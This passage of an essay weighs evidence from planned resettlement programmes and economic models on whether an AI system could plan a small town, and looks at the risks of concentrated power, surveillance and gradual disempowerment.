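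The settlers could not choose where they went. They waited at a transit camp, usually for a few days, and then officials sent them to whichever settlement was opening. In a survey of 348 families just before they left, 82% knew nothing about the soil or climate of their destination. Many planners saw no problem with this because they believed that Javanese and Balinese farmers would do better than the local people anywhere.

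Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2016), in *Skill Transferability, Migration, and Development*, realised that this carelessness had created a natural experiment. Because officials ignored farmers' backgrounds, some villages received people from similar places, while others received people whose experience was of little use there. Comparing the villages shows how much farmers' knowledge of their home region helped them in the new one.

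The economists measured how closely each settler's home district matched the new village. They used features such as rainfall, temperature, slope, and the texture and acidity of the soil, and put them on a common scale so that they could add up the gaps:

distance = |gap in rainfall| + |gap in slope| + |gap in soil acidity| + …

A village's similarity score is high when the average distance across its settlers is small. Among 814 villages, the economists then compared those with similar land but different scores.

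A rise of one standard deviation in the score, roughly the difference between an average village and one in the top sixth, raised rice yields by 20%, or half a tonne per hectare on an average of 2.5 tonnes. That is about twice the gap in yields between farmers with no schooling and those who finished junior secondary school. The effect is still about 17% with the fullest set of controls. Knowledge of soil mattered most. These yields come from 2001 and 2002, when the villages were 13 to 23 years old, so settlers in low-scoring villages still had not caught up.

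The result is more convincing because the score made almost no difference to yields of cash crops such as oil palm and rubber, which farmers tend in much the same way everywhere. If the well-matched villages had just had better roads or healthier settlers, their cash crops should have done better too. So the argument that planning fails because it ignores or destroys local knowledge is right about something important, and for rice the loss is now measurable. But the loss fell mainly on the worst-matched third of villages, where the rice harvest was barely enough to live on. In the other villages, a closer match made little difference.

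The economists also simulated a planner who fills the villages one at a time, choosing for each the settlers whose home districts resemble it most. Total rice output was 27% higher in the simulation than in reality. Nobody would have had to record what the farmers knew about soil, because the planner needed to know only where they had learned it. Officials at the time largely lacked the data to do this and had little interest in it. The simulation is only a rough guide, since it measures rice output and ignores whom people wanted to live near.

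To judge how well the villages did overall, Bazzi and colleagues compared them with the many sites that the government had selected but abandoned when it cut the budget after oil prices collapsed in the mid-1980s. The settled villages ended up with more than twice the population density of the abandoned sites and about 60% more farm output. Their yields per hectare were not significantly higher, and neither was their nighttime light seen from space, which economists use as a stand-in for income.

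In a 1984 survey, 71% of settlers said they earned more than before the move, and 11% said they earned the same. This is plausible for labourers who had been given land, but respondents may have said what they thought the programme's officials wanted to hear. These figures also don't measure what people who already lived nearby lost because of the new villages.

The villages came from a ministry's census of its settlements, so they weren't chosen to illustrate a point. Accurate books about them could give opposite impressions, depending on whether they covered the hungry villages in the worst-matched third or the more successful rest.

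### Families moved out of slums

In Ahmedabad, in western India, roughly 500 people living in slums entered a lottery for better houses on the edge of the city, and just over 100 won. Because chance alone decided who won, the losers show what would probably have happened to the winners without the programme.

Barnhardt, Field and Pande (2016), in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?*, compared the two groups fourteen years later. Winners reported better housing, but their incomes were no higher and their families no better educated. They were also more cut off from relatives and members of their caste, and had fewer people to turn to for help in a bad year. Thirty-four per cent never moved in and another 32% later left, so only about a third were still there. The economists judged the long-run economic value of the programme "negligible". Some families may still have benefited, since those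 who stayed presumably preferred the new houses to what they could have had elsewhere.

*Housing Relocation in Developing Countries*, a Chicago Policy Review commentary on the study, suggests moving whole neighbourhoods together or improving slums where they are. The experience of Tanzania's slums is discouraging for improving slums in place, but a programme in Chile gives the idea more support.

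Between 1979 and 1985, Chile's military government cleared many of Santiago's slums. It moved most of the residents to public housing in poor districts and built new housing on site for the rest. In *Sent Away*, the economists Fernanda Rojas-Ampuero and Felipe Carrera traced the children of both groups into adulthood. Those whose families had to move earned about 10% less and had about half a year less schooling than those whose families stayed. Both groups received new housing from the same government, so housing quality cannot explain the gap. The move itself and the districts where the families ended up probably caused it. But the government did not choose at random which slums to relocate, so the groups may have differed from the start in unrecorded ways. The study also compares only two planned outcomes, so it does not show whether either was better than the old slum.

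### What separated good results from bad

| Programme | What planners decided | Did residents choose? | Neighbours and relatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New plots in Tanzanian cities | Plots, roads, water | Yes | Mostly newcomers | Larger houses; gains in land value far above cost in Dar es Salaam |
| Improved slums in Tanzanian cities | Roads, water | Already lived there | Largely stayed together | Housing no better than nearby |
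| Indonesian villages | Site, house, land | Chose to go, but not where | Mixed with strangers | More output, same yields |
| Ahmedabad lottery | House and its location | Yes | Left behind | Better housing, no rise in income |
| Santiago clearances | House and its location | No | Left their home districts | Children earned less than those rehoused on the spot |

Planners seem to do well with streets and pipes and badly with livelihoods, but when they decide where people live, they often plan part of the residents' livelihoods without noticing. In Tanzania, the same government succeeded with city plots and failed with farms in the same period. In Ahmedabad, planners provided only houses, but a house on the edge of the city also determines how far people live from work and from relatives who might lend them money. An AI system that matched households to flats by size and rent could make the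 same mistake, for example by housing a grandmother across town from the children she looks after.

Choice seems to help, but it doesn't turn a weak plan into a good one. The winners in Ahmedabad were free to say no, and the programme still did little for them. Their freedom did limit the damage, because the third of winners who expected the move to be a mistake could stay at home. Choice may also help people find land that suits them. In Indonesia, people who moved to the outer islands outside the programme tended to settle in places that resembled the ones they came from. Without soil maps, they did much of the matching that the planners had neglected.

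There is also some evidence for keeping neighbours together. In the median Indonesian village, two settlers picked at random had only a 12% chance of coming from the same home district. Villages where more settlers shared an origin grew more rice, though yields seemed to fall again once the concentration was fairly high. The economists are not certain about the fall, but they suggest that settlers who all come from one place miss what outsiders could teach them. They also found that yields were about a quarter higher for each standard deviation of similarity between the settlers' languages and the local one, probably in part because those settlers could learn from local farmers. A planner would therefore want to keep old neighbours together and settle them near people who already knew the land.

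Five programmes are too few to show how much each of these things matters. Even if each is treated as a simple yes or no, there are eight possible combinations, and the programmes cover only some of them. In the clearest success, people moved voluntarily, planning covered only plots, roads and water, and the sites were in fast-growing cities where well-placed land was bound to become valuable. Any of these could explain most of the result. The outcomes are also hard to compare, since one study measures land values, another rice, and another children's earnings as adults.

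The studies are a selected sample, because economists can only study a programme this way if it left behind a sharp boundary, a lottery or a set of abandoned sites. This is a much better way to choose cases than looking for disasters, since a lottery is held before anyone knows how things will look fourteen years later. But it cannot show what share of planned settlements fail. That would require a list of every settlement that governments planned in some period, compiled without regard to how they turned out. The closest example here is Indonesia's census of its settlements, where the average village grew about as much rice per hectare as the sites that the government never settled.

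## The case that AI would know more and adapt faster

Indonesia's officials sent settlers to whichever village was opening next, partly because they lacked the data to match two million people to suitable land. An AI system with soil maps and a list of home districts could do the matching in minutes. People who are hopeful about AI planning think many of the old failures had similar causes. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, attributes the failure of twentieth-century central planning mainly to human planners' inability to manage the data and computation. If that is right, the argument from analogy fails at its third step, because an AI system would not have the limitation that caused the failures.

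In the town of 5,000, the system could start by interviewing everyone. Twenty minutes with each resident adds up to nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person, who would forget most of the early conversations by the end. A language model could conduct all the interviews in an evening and search the transcripts whenever it revised the plan. It could also let residents choose the subject. A grandmother could mention that she wants school to end before the market closes, which a census form would not record. This weakens the objection that somebody has to decide in advance which data to record, although somebody still has to decide how much her remark should count.

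The system could then revise its plan every week. In an essay on AI and central planning, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) quotes Hayek's remark that the economic problem is mainly one of adapting quickly to change. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes this as a problem of reaction time, in addition to the problem of collecting knowledge. News from a village may be out of date by the time the centre has gathered it, made a decision and sent back an order. This delay was a good reason to distrust a ministry that issued one plan a year, but it is a weaker objection to a system that reads yesterday's bus records overnight. Speed helps only where results come in quickly, though, as they do with buses. Even a system that rewrote its plan for an Indonesian village every week would have had to wait for the harvest to see whether the farmers' skills suited the soil.

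Past planners wrote few plans because each one took skilled people a long time, which is one reason Tanzania used much the same model village everywhere. In a town of 5,000, an AI system could write a plan for each resident, fitting a nurse's shifts around her son's school day, for example. If the old schemes did harm because they were uniform, an AI planner could more easily avoid that harm, since it would have much less need for uniformity.

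The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports that some scholars and policymakers now think AI could lift the informational limits that long seemed to doom state planning. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the debate has reopened because neither Hayek nor Ludwig von Mises, an earlier critic of central planning, gave a clear and conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. The question is therefore how far AI could lift those limits, and economists have tried to identify what the answer depends on.

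### When local control wins

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) make the most careful version of the hopeful case in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*. They ask who should control the assets of a business, using a chain of cafés as one example. Each café has ovens and a manager who knows the neighbourhood. Either she or headquarters could own the ovens, and the owner decides what to do when something happens that no contract covers.

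Before the cafés earn anything, the managers and headquarters each put in effort that a contract cannot enforce, such as learning what people nearby like to eat. Afterwards they divide the *surplus*, the value of what they produced together, by the Shapley value. This rule from game theory gives each party the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the parties could have joined. Somebody who could produce little without the others gets a smaller share, and so has less reason to make an effort. The best arrangement gives people the strongest reasons to put in useful effort.

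Two quantities describe the business. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable a bit of extra effort becomes when one centre directs several cafés' assets together. If λ is 1, coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could get with her own café and no help from headquarters. It runs from 0, for a café that is worthless without the chain, to 1, for a café that would do just as well alone.

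Suppose the manager's knowledge cannot leave her head. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that she should then own the ovens, however large λ is. If headquarters owned them and she left, nobody there would know what to bake, so owning them gives headquarters no stronger reason to make an effort. Without the ovens, the manager could not earn a living from what she had learned if her dealings with the chain broke down, so she would put less effort into learning about the neighbourhood. This is Hayek's conclusion that decisions belong with the person on the spot, but it rests on her reasons for acquiring knowledge as well as on the difficulty of passing it on.

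AI matters in this model because it could make her knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think it does so by making old records searchable, learning skills from recordings of experts at work, and finding patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper used to know which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Now, they write, Walmart's analysts in Bentonville, Arkansas, can learn such things from till data. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, coordination starts to favour central ownership. With two cafés, central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

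### Ten cafés

A head office can know everything about its cafés and still be unable to think about them all at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore add two more quantities, the number of local units, *N*, and the number that the centre can process in time to act, *K*. If all the managers' efforts are equally valuable, central control is better when

λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)).

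Suppose there are ten cafés, with α = 0.5 and λ = 2, so that a manager could get half the value alone and coordination doubles it. The second bracket is 1 + 0.5 × 11/9, or about 1.61. If headquarters can process all ten cafés, *N*/*K* is 1 and the threshold is about 1.61. λ is above that, so central control does better. If headquarters can process only five, *N*/*K* is 2 and the threshold doubles to about 3.22. λ is now below the threshold, so the condition fails.

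The threshold comes from adding up the ten managers' incentives to make an effort. One unit is the value of a manager's extra effort when she works with headquarters on her café alone. With ten cafés, the Shapley value gives this partnership a weight of 9/22. Under central control, each café that headquarters can process contributes 9/22 × 2, and the others contribute nothing. Under local control, every café contributes 9/22 plus half of α, which is the manager's reward for being able to manage alone. The managers' other incentives are the same under both arrangements.

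| Cafés headquarters can process (*K*) | Threshold for λ | Managers' incentives, central control | Managers' incentives, local control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 8.18 | 6.59 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 6.55 | 6.59 |
| 5 | 3.22 | 4.09 | 6.59 |

Central control is better if λ is above the threshold, but it may also be better if λ is below it, because the sum leaves out headquarters' own effort. With five cafés processed, headquarters gets as much from its partnerships as under local control, since half as many cafés are each worth twice as much. It also gets a share for what it could produce alone with everything it owns. So under central control headquarters has a stronger reason to work, while the managers have a weaker one. If the chain's success depends mainly on headquarters' work, for example because it designs the whole menu, its extra effort could outweigh what the managers stop doing.

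The formula is simpler for a large town. When *N* is 5,000, (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1) is almost exactly 1, so a system that could process every resident would need a λ only a little over 1 + α, which is never much more than 2. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise *K* a good deal. They wrote in 2025 that a model could take in up to a couple of thousand pages at once. That is less than one page per resident, but models can also look up the pages they need. A centre also needs less communication. They count 90 one-way links among ten cafés that all deal directly with one another, which ten links to a centre would replace. For 5,000 residents the figures are about 25 million and 5,000, though nobody in a real town tries to coordinate with everyone else.

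But one λ cannot describe everything in a town. The nurse's shift, the bus and the school day depend closely on one another, so λ is probably high for them and α low, and the model supports planning them together. Two families sharing a Sunday lunch need almost nothing from anyone else. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume one λ for every combination of assets, which they call a strong assumption. Their model is therefore a better guide to which decisions a town should centralise than to whether an AI system should run the town.

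### What shops have shown

Central control has already worked with far cruder computers. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at its headquarters to forecast each shop's customers and tell staff when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its Bentonville headquarters by satellite from 1987, and by 1991 a central system was generating a separate restocking order for each store. Central managers decided what every store would sell. In both companies one centre issued many different plans, which supports the claim that a single planner need not treat every place alike.

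Retailers such as Walmart are weaker evidence about towns, because they learn from sales whether a plan has worked, and a customer who dislikes the choice can shop elsewhere. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, adds that planning inside a company works only because markets outside it supply prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest American retailers raised their share of sales from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This suggests that size and central control helped them, but most of the rise came before modern AI, and market share does not measure whether neighbourhoods were better off.

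A small experiment with AI models gave less support to central direction. Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* compared three ways of doing 15 tasks. One strong model worked alone, or it acted as a hub that divided each task among three other models, or three models bid for the work in a simple market. The hub cost $5.33 and averaged 6.7 out of 10. The market and the lone model both averaged 7.2, but the market cost $1.34 and the lone model $1.69. The lone model did well at programming, where the parts of a design have to fit together. The market did best on reasoning problems, where a second model could try after the first had failed. Fifteen tasks are very few, and models bidding for work are not much like residents. Still, a similar split would make sense for a town, with one planner drawing up the bus timetable and several people trying out uses for an empty hall.

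### Limits that the economists accept

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's conclusions depend on the existence of what they call transformative AI, meaning systems that can do all the cognitive work people do. Even then, they expect some decisions to remain local. People may still be better at reading a face or a tone of voice, and learning systems that do well on common cases can fail on the many rare ones. The economists also count preferences as a kind of knowledge, and say that machines may always struggle to learn them perfectly, especially unusual ones.

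The need for speed does not always favour central decisions either. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect local decisions to do better in turbulent times, when somebody has to react to what is happening nearby. Some people may also want a human being to make certain decisions, such as a judge's sentence, even if a machine would decide as well. In a town, choosing a holiday or settling a quarrel between neighbours could easily be such decisions.

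They think most of these exceptions will shrink to a small share of the economy as AI improves. They may be right about the economy, but exceptions that make up little of it can still be a large part of how people live. A family's religious observance, or the hour at which it eats together, adds almost nothing to the economy, yet an unusual preference about either may be the one that matters most to the family.

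### What counts as better

The main objection to using this model for a town is that everyone in the model agrees on what to increase. The café managers and headquarters can disagree about how to divide the surplus, but they all want more of it. Surplus here means output, which a chain can measure in money, while a way of life has no agreed measure of this kind.

Without a measure, λ has no value either. Suppose the system staggers shifts so that the buses are less crowded. Coordination is then a gain if we count minutes of travel, but a loss if we count evenings when the whole choir can rehearse. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that λ is never less than 1, so their model cannot represent coordination that reduces the value of what people do. That assumption is reasonable for cafés, whose owners would drop a scheme that lost money, but the town's accounts would not show that the choir had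 stopped meeting.

A simulation from June 2026 illustrates how much depends on the measure. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computational planner with two kinds of simulated market in an invented economy of 150 sectors. Each was scored by its loss, a weighted total of eleven things including unmet need, inequality, corruption and administrative cost. Across ten invented worlds, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 and 0.27 for the markets. The planner also had the lowest loss under every set of weights tested.

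The planner won however the program weighted the harms, but this does not answer the objection, because every set of weights covered the same eleven items and residents who cared most about something else could not add it. Fernández Salguero acknowledges other problems. The program fixed the planner's violations of rights at zero. It let the planner use the table of which industries supply which, while the firms made no use of it, and in a typical world it gave about 41% of sectors no firm. Fernández Salguero concludes that the simulation does not establish that planning is better in reality.

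A more ambitious reply is that AI would not have to rely on one measure. Cosmos Institute quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that AI can embody "the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans", as no individual or group ever could. On this view, no official has to decide what a good life is, because the system takes account of everyone's own idea of it. This is a strong answer to the complaint that planners leave people out, because nine councillors cannot keep the wishes of 5,000 people in mind, and Brasília's planners did not plan even for workers they could see.

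However, knowing everyone's preferences does not settle what to do when they conflict. The French mathematician Condorcet noticed this problem in the eighteenth century. Suppose the town must choose a market day and has three groups of equal size. The first prefers Saturday, then Wednesday, then Sunday. The second prefers Wednesday, then Sunday, then Saturday. The third prefers Sunday, then Saturday, then Wednesday. Two thirds of residents prefer Saturday to Wednesday, two thirds prefer Wednesday to Sunday, and two thirds prefer Sunday to Saturday. Even if a system knew all 5,000 rankings perfectly, whichever day it picked, there would be another day that a majority preferred.

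The system could ask how strongly people feel, but it would still have to decide whether a stallholder's wish for Saturday outweighs a churchgoer's objection to Sunday, and it could not settle that by collecting more data about either of them. Communities usually resolve such conflicts with a procedure that most people accept even when they dislike the result. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) points out that in an election, the information is spread among the voters while a trusted commission does the computation centrally. An AI planner could do the commission's work very well, but voters do not normally expect the people who count the votes to choose the voting system too.

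Others would measure benefit one person at a time. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute propose AI intermediaries that would represent groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much good they had done. In the town, such a system might judge a school timetable by asking each family how the term had gone. Cosmos Institute objects that the payments would depend on the system's working definition of human benefit, which few people would inspect. This is a weakness, though asking families is better than counting buses and assuming families are content. The system would still have to weigh one family's good term against another's bad one.

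### Hayek after AI

Heng-Fu Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig directly. (A catalogue dates the paper April 2025, but the paper discusses their September 2025 chapter, so it is probably later.) Zou grants that AI substantially strengthens the case for some planning, because it improves prediction, logistics and data collection. But like Cosmos Institute, he argues that more computing power would not solve Hayek's problem, because people create much of the relevant knowledge by acting. He adds that the prices a system can simulate are not those that real buyers and sellers would have reached.

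Davidson makes much the same point by separating information, the stock of what people already know, from knowledge, the flow of new discoveries. Both arguments are stronger against planning a national economy than against planning a town, because a town can buy bread and diesel at prices set outside it and can make some discoveries by trying out a new timetable.

The part of Zou's case that applies best to the town is about honesty. Residents have little reason to mislead an interviewer who is only curious, but a good deal of reason to mislead one that allocates the flats. A nurse who finds evening shifts inconvenient will soon learn to call them impossible, and her neighbours will do the same. Questioning everybody is then less of an advantage, because the 5,000 answers are exaggerated. The system could compare what people say with what they do, but that means watching them more closely,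 and Zou lists surveillance among the dangers of comprehensive planning.

Under a Groves mechanism, a type of rule from economics, each person's payment depends on how their answer affects everyone else, so nobody gains by exaggerating. It works if people can put a money value on every outcome and that value does not depend on how much money they have. That is a fair approximation for a company bidding for a radio licence but a poor one for a low-wage family that needs a ground-floor flat. Fernández Salguero's simulation included a simpler test, in which people who exaggerated were penalised and ended up worse off on average. The paper notes that this was not a true Groves mechanism and showed only that the chosen penalties deterred one kind of lie.

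Residents may also have agents that negotiate for them, as people at Edge Esmeralda already did. A University at Buffalo commentary argues that, once AI systems become economic actors, a planning AI would have to model the behaviour of the others. If the nurse's agent can work out which answers lead to better shifts, the planner will learn as much about the agent as about the nurse.

Zou concludes that AI should help people make discoveries in many places instead of replacing them with central control. Seb Krier also favours decentralised coordination in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model allows for this, because knowledge can pass from the centre to local managers as well as the other way. If headquarters' information becomes easy to pass on, the café managers may be able to do without headquarters, though the economists expect the centre to keep its advantage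 wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. In the town, the system could publish its forecasts for the buses and wards, and two nurses could use them to swap shifts without telling the system why.

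## The case that the danger lies in power over residents

Two nurses can swap shifts without explaining themselves only if whoever runs the system allows it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of the cafés leaves out the possibility that the owner wants something the managers would hate. Critics who worry about power start from that possibility. They think the old planners did harm because nobody could stop them, and that a better-informed planner could do more harm.

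In a Project Syndicate essay, Acemoglu writes that he would still worry about the concentration of power in a central authority even if an AI system could do all the collecting and computing that markets do now, which he doubts. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, which he attributes to Stalin's aims rather than to a failure to compute the right allocation of grain. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, for political reasons and possibly because he wanted to devastate Ukraine. On this account, better information would mainly have helped him find the grain that peasants had hidden.

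Historians still disagree about how far Stalin intended the deaths, and his information was probably worse than Acemoglu suggests, because Soviet officials overestimated the 1932 harvest. But ignorance cannot explain why the government kept exporting grain after reports of starvation had reached Moscow, or why it ordered the police in January 1933 to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine in search of food.

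The economist Amartya Sen has argued that rulers do not go hungry in a famine, so they have little reason to prevent one unless newspapers can report it and voters can punish them for it. In *Authoritarian High Modernism*, the third chapter of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott applies the same reasoning to planning. He writes that planners in a democracy must adjust their schemes to local opinion or lose the next election.

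### Scott's four conditions

Each of Scott's conditions contributes something different to a disaster. A state that has surveyed, counted and recorded its society is able to reorder it. High-modernist belief makes officials want to do so. An authoritarian government can force a plan through. When civil society is weak, with few independent associations, unions, churches or newspapers through which people can act together, there is nothing to stop the plan.

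None of these is enough alone. Every modern state has made its society legible, and most have done so without starving anyone. Scott is fairly sympathetic to the early high modernists. Nineteenth-century doctors and engineers who could have saved many lives often had to fight popular prejudice and property interests, and citizens who wanted help supported nearly all of their schemes. He was troubled by the claim that science could supply a single correct answer to social questions. People who believe this tend to see objectors as ignorant and politics as a delay. They may also be so sure of a better future that they demand large sacrifices for it now.

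The anthropologist James Ferguson described a mild case of this in Lesotho, where a development project of the 1970s and 1980s set out to improve how farmers managed their cattle. Many of the owners worked in South African mines and kept cattle as retirement savings, but the project's staff thought tradition stopped them from selling animals, even in a drought. When the project fenced off common pasture, villagers tore down the fence. The project did not meet its own goals, but it extended the presence of a repressive government into a remote and resistant area. It also turned the political question of who should have the land into a technical one about livestock. Ferguson called this kind of development an "anti-politics machine". If he is right, a plan can fail the residents and still give the planners more power, so counting a plan's failures misses some of its effects.

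Scott thought that war, depression, revolution and colonial rule gave high modernists their best chances, because each lets a state do more without much opposition. During the First World War, the industrialist Walther Rathenau took charge of Germany's raw materials, and his planning helped keep the armies supplied long after most observers expected a collapse. Lenin took the German war economy as a model for socialism. In liberal democracies, three things usually restrained such planners: the belief that part of life is private, an economy too complex for officials to manage in detail and, most importantly, elected institutions through which people could object.

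Brasília fits this account fairly well. An elected president built it, shopkeepers could move their doors, and the city was disappointing but not catastrophic. But the cases Scott selected cannot show how often the four conditions occur together without a disaster.

### The conditions in a town of 5,000

| Condition | Advice to one person | Defaults and rules | Planning the whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
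| Legible society | Officials learn little unless they can read the conversations | Needs totals, such as how many parents work evenings | Needs details of each household's work, home and family |
| High-modernist belief | Unlikely, since the user can disagree | Possible if the council stops reviewing the defaults | A strong temptation, since one plan covers everything |
| Authoritarian power | None, unless an employer or landlord enforces the advice | Courts and elections can limit it | One controller has a hold on flats, shifts and school places |
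| Weak civil society | Matters little | Residents live under the same rule and can oppose it together | Residents are newcomers with different plans |

Only legibility comes with the AI system itself. The other three depend mostly on the people and institutions around it, and the town, in a democracy with working courts, would start without an authoritarian government. But a system that planned everything could make those three conditions more likely.

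High modernism can take hold even if the system believes nothing, as long as councillors treat its plan as the correct answer. They might well do so if the system can write a fluent defence of whatever it proposes. But the same system could draft five quite different plans in an afternoon, and councillors who have to choose among them will find it harder to believe that only one is right.

Controlling residents also takes less force than it used to. Tanzania's officials needed lorries and militia to move people. If one system assigns the nurse's flat, her shift and her son's school place, whoever controls that system can make her life very difficult without using force.

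A new town also starts with a weak civil society, because most of its residents are strangers to one another. Personal plans would spare them the harms of a uniform plan, but might also keep civil society weak by depriving them of a shared reason to organise. Brasília's missing street corners gave its residents a common complaint. If every household has its own timetable, the nurse may never discover that 300 other people resent theirs for similar reasons.

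### Records for service and for control

States have always had selfish reasons to look after their people, since healthy and educated subjects pay more tax and make better soldiers. The records a state needs to help people also make it possible to control them. The US Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in its first four months (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*), and by 1940 it was paying benefits to 222,000 elderly people, which it could not have done without identifying them. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans from the 1940 census, and the army used them to plan their removal from the West Coast. People had answered the census without knowing that the army would use it this way.

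Machine learning extends this kind of record-keeping to material that officials had no time to look at, such as millions of photographs. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the combination of scale and legibility appeals especially to institutions that want to keep control over large populations. The people being watched may have no practical way to opt out. For example, Clearview AI, which collected images of faces from the internet, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send it a picture of their government ID.

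Albert and colleagues also defend some attempts to fool these systems. A face-recognition program cannot tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber, so engineers who teach it to see past masks help the police against both. The town has a similar problem with residents who describe an inconvenient shift as impossible. An economist would call this misreporting that spoils the plan. Scott, who had lived among poor Malaysian farmers who dragged their feet and pretended to comply, called such tactics "weapons of the weak". Penalties for exaggeration would make the town's plan more accurate, but they would also remove one of the few ways to resist it for residents who cannot win an argument with the council.

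### What people never disclosed

A census mostly records people's own answers, and people can lie or refuse to respond. Inferring facts about them from other data removes much of that protection. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, notes that companies can use people's data to predict their sexual orientation, religion, political opinions, drug use, and whether their parents separated.

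In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel tested how well a model could predict personal traits from the Facebook likes of 58,000 volunteers. Given one gay man and one straight man at random, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked any explicitly gay group, so the model relied mostly on likes with no obvious connection to being gay.

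In the town, the system might infer that the nurse is pregnant before she has told anyone, because she has stopped buying wine and started booking mid-morning clinic appointments. It could use this to find her a larger flat, or the hospital could use it to pass her over for a permanent post. She could not correct or contest the inference if nobody had shown it to her.

Many such inferences would also be wrong, especially about rare traits. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 residents have some trait, and the system is right 80% of the time both about people who have it and about people who don't. It will correctly identify 160 of the 200, but it will also wrongly identify 960 of the other 4,800. So only one in seven of the 1,120 people it identifies will have the trait.

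A system that describes people inaccurately can still be used to harm them. In a 2019 Pew survey that Rinehart cites, only 13% of Facebook users said that the company's advertising categories described them very accurately, and 27% felt that the categories misrepresented them. Rinehart, who is white, found himself in a category called "African-American multicultural affinity". Yet according to a complaint by the National Fair Housing Alliance, landlords could use Facebook's tools to hide housing advertisements from people of a particular sex, religion or family status. In a 2022 settlement, Facebook's parent company agreed to change its advertising system. Newer systems probably describe people better, which would reduce the mistakes but make deliberate exclusion easier.

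### When institutions no longer need people

Even Stalin's government needed peasants to grow the next year's grain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of dependence has protected people more than they realise, and that AI could end it.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may have even more influence because institutions need them. A state needs taxes, workers, soldiers and everyday compliance, so even a dictatorship has some reason to keep its people healthy and educated. It also needs police officers and officials, who can refuse an order or bend a rule.

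AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes will come mainly from the profits they generate, and automated police would not refuse orders. This could happen without anyone planning it, because firms and states that insist on human workers would lose ground to rivals that do not. The changes would also reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from replacing workers could spend the money influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, with low crime and good services, but have little influence over their government. In absolute disempowerment, they may struggle to meet basic needs.

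This argument suggests that Tanzania's poor harvests, though they hurt the farmers, also limited how long the government could keep them in the planned villages. If machines had grown the food, the government could have kept them there much longer.

The same could happen in the town of 5,000 without anyone being cruel. Today, a hospital has to take complaints about evening shifts fairly seriously, because it needs nurses and some of them might quit. If machines did most of the nursing and a data centre paid most of the town's taxes, the town could ignore the nurse with little effect on its hospital or its tax revenue.

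The main historical evidence for this is the rentier state, a country whose government gets its income largely from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that such governments become more independent of their people. Political scientists disagree about how strong the effect is, and Norway is a difficult case for the argument, because it was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on retired people, partly because they vote, even though they do little paid work and no military service. These cases suggest that rights can outlast an institution's need for the people who hold them, at least where the rights came first. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that no state has yet been able to dispense with nearly all of its people.

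Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. In it, each change reinforces the next and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. He expects people to react early, because they respond to what they believe is coming. Customers who think a bank is about to fail will withdraw their money, and the bank may then fail even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect powerful AI could form political movements and pass new laws before the technology arrives.

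Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and organise. They think people might still fail, because the companies that gain from replacing workers would also gain the means to resist regulation. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't show that it would succeed. Timing probably matters a great deal, since a strike by nurses works only while the hospital needs them.

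### A government that residents can read

If planners are dangerous because nobody can check them, AI might help by making them easier to check. Caputo uses *scrutability* to mean how well outsiders can understand the government, including why it made a decision and who was responsible. Caputo describes this as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility.

Caputo thinks that American government has faced the same trap since Congress created a commission to regulate the railways in 1887. Complicated problems require experts, but judges, legislators and voters cannot follow the experts' reasoning. Justice John Paul Stevens of the Supreme Court once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts therefore came to check whether officials had followed the right procedure, and the procedures multiplied. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air took three years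 to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. Such records are public, but very few people have time to read them.

A language model could quickly translate technical material, identify the assumptions a decision depends on, and answer questions about a long record at low cost. The nurse could ask why she works evenings and learn that the plan gives shorter bus queues more weight than her son's bedtime. A local newspaper could ask the same question about everyone's shifts.

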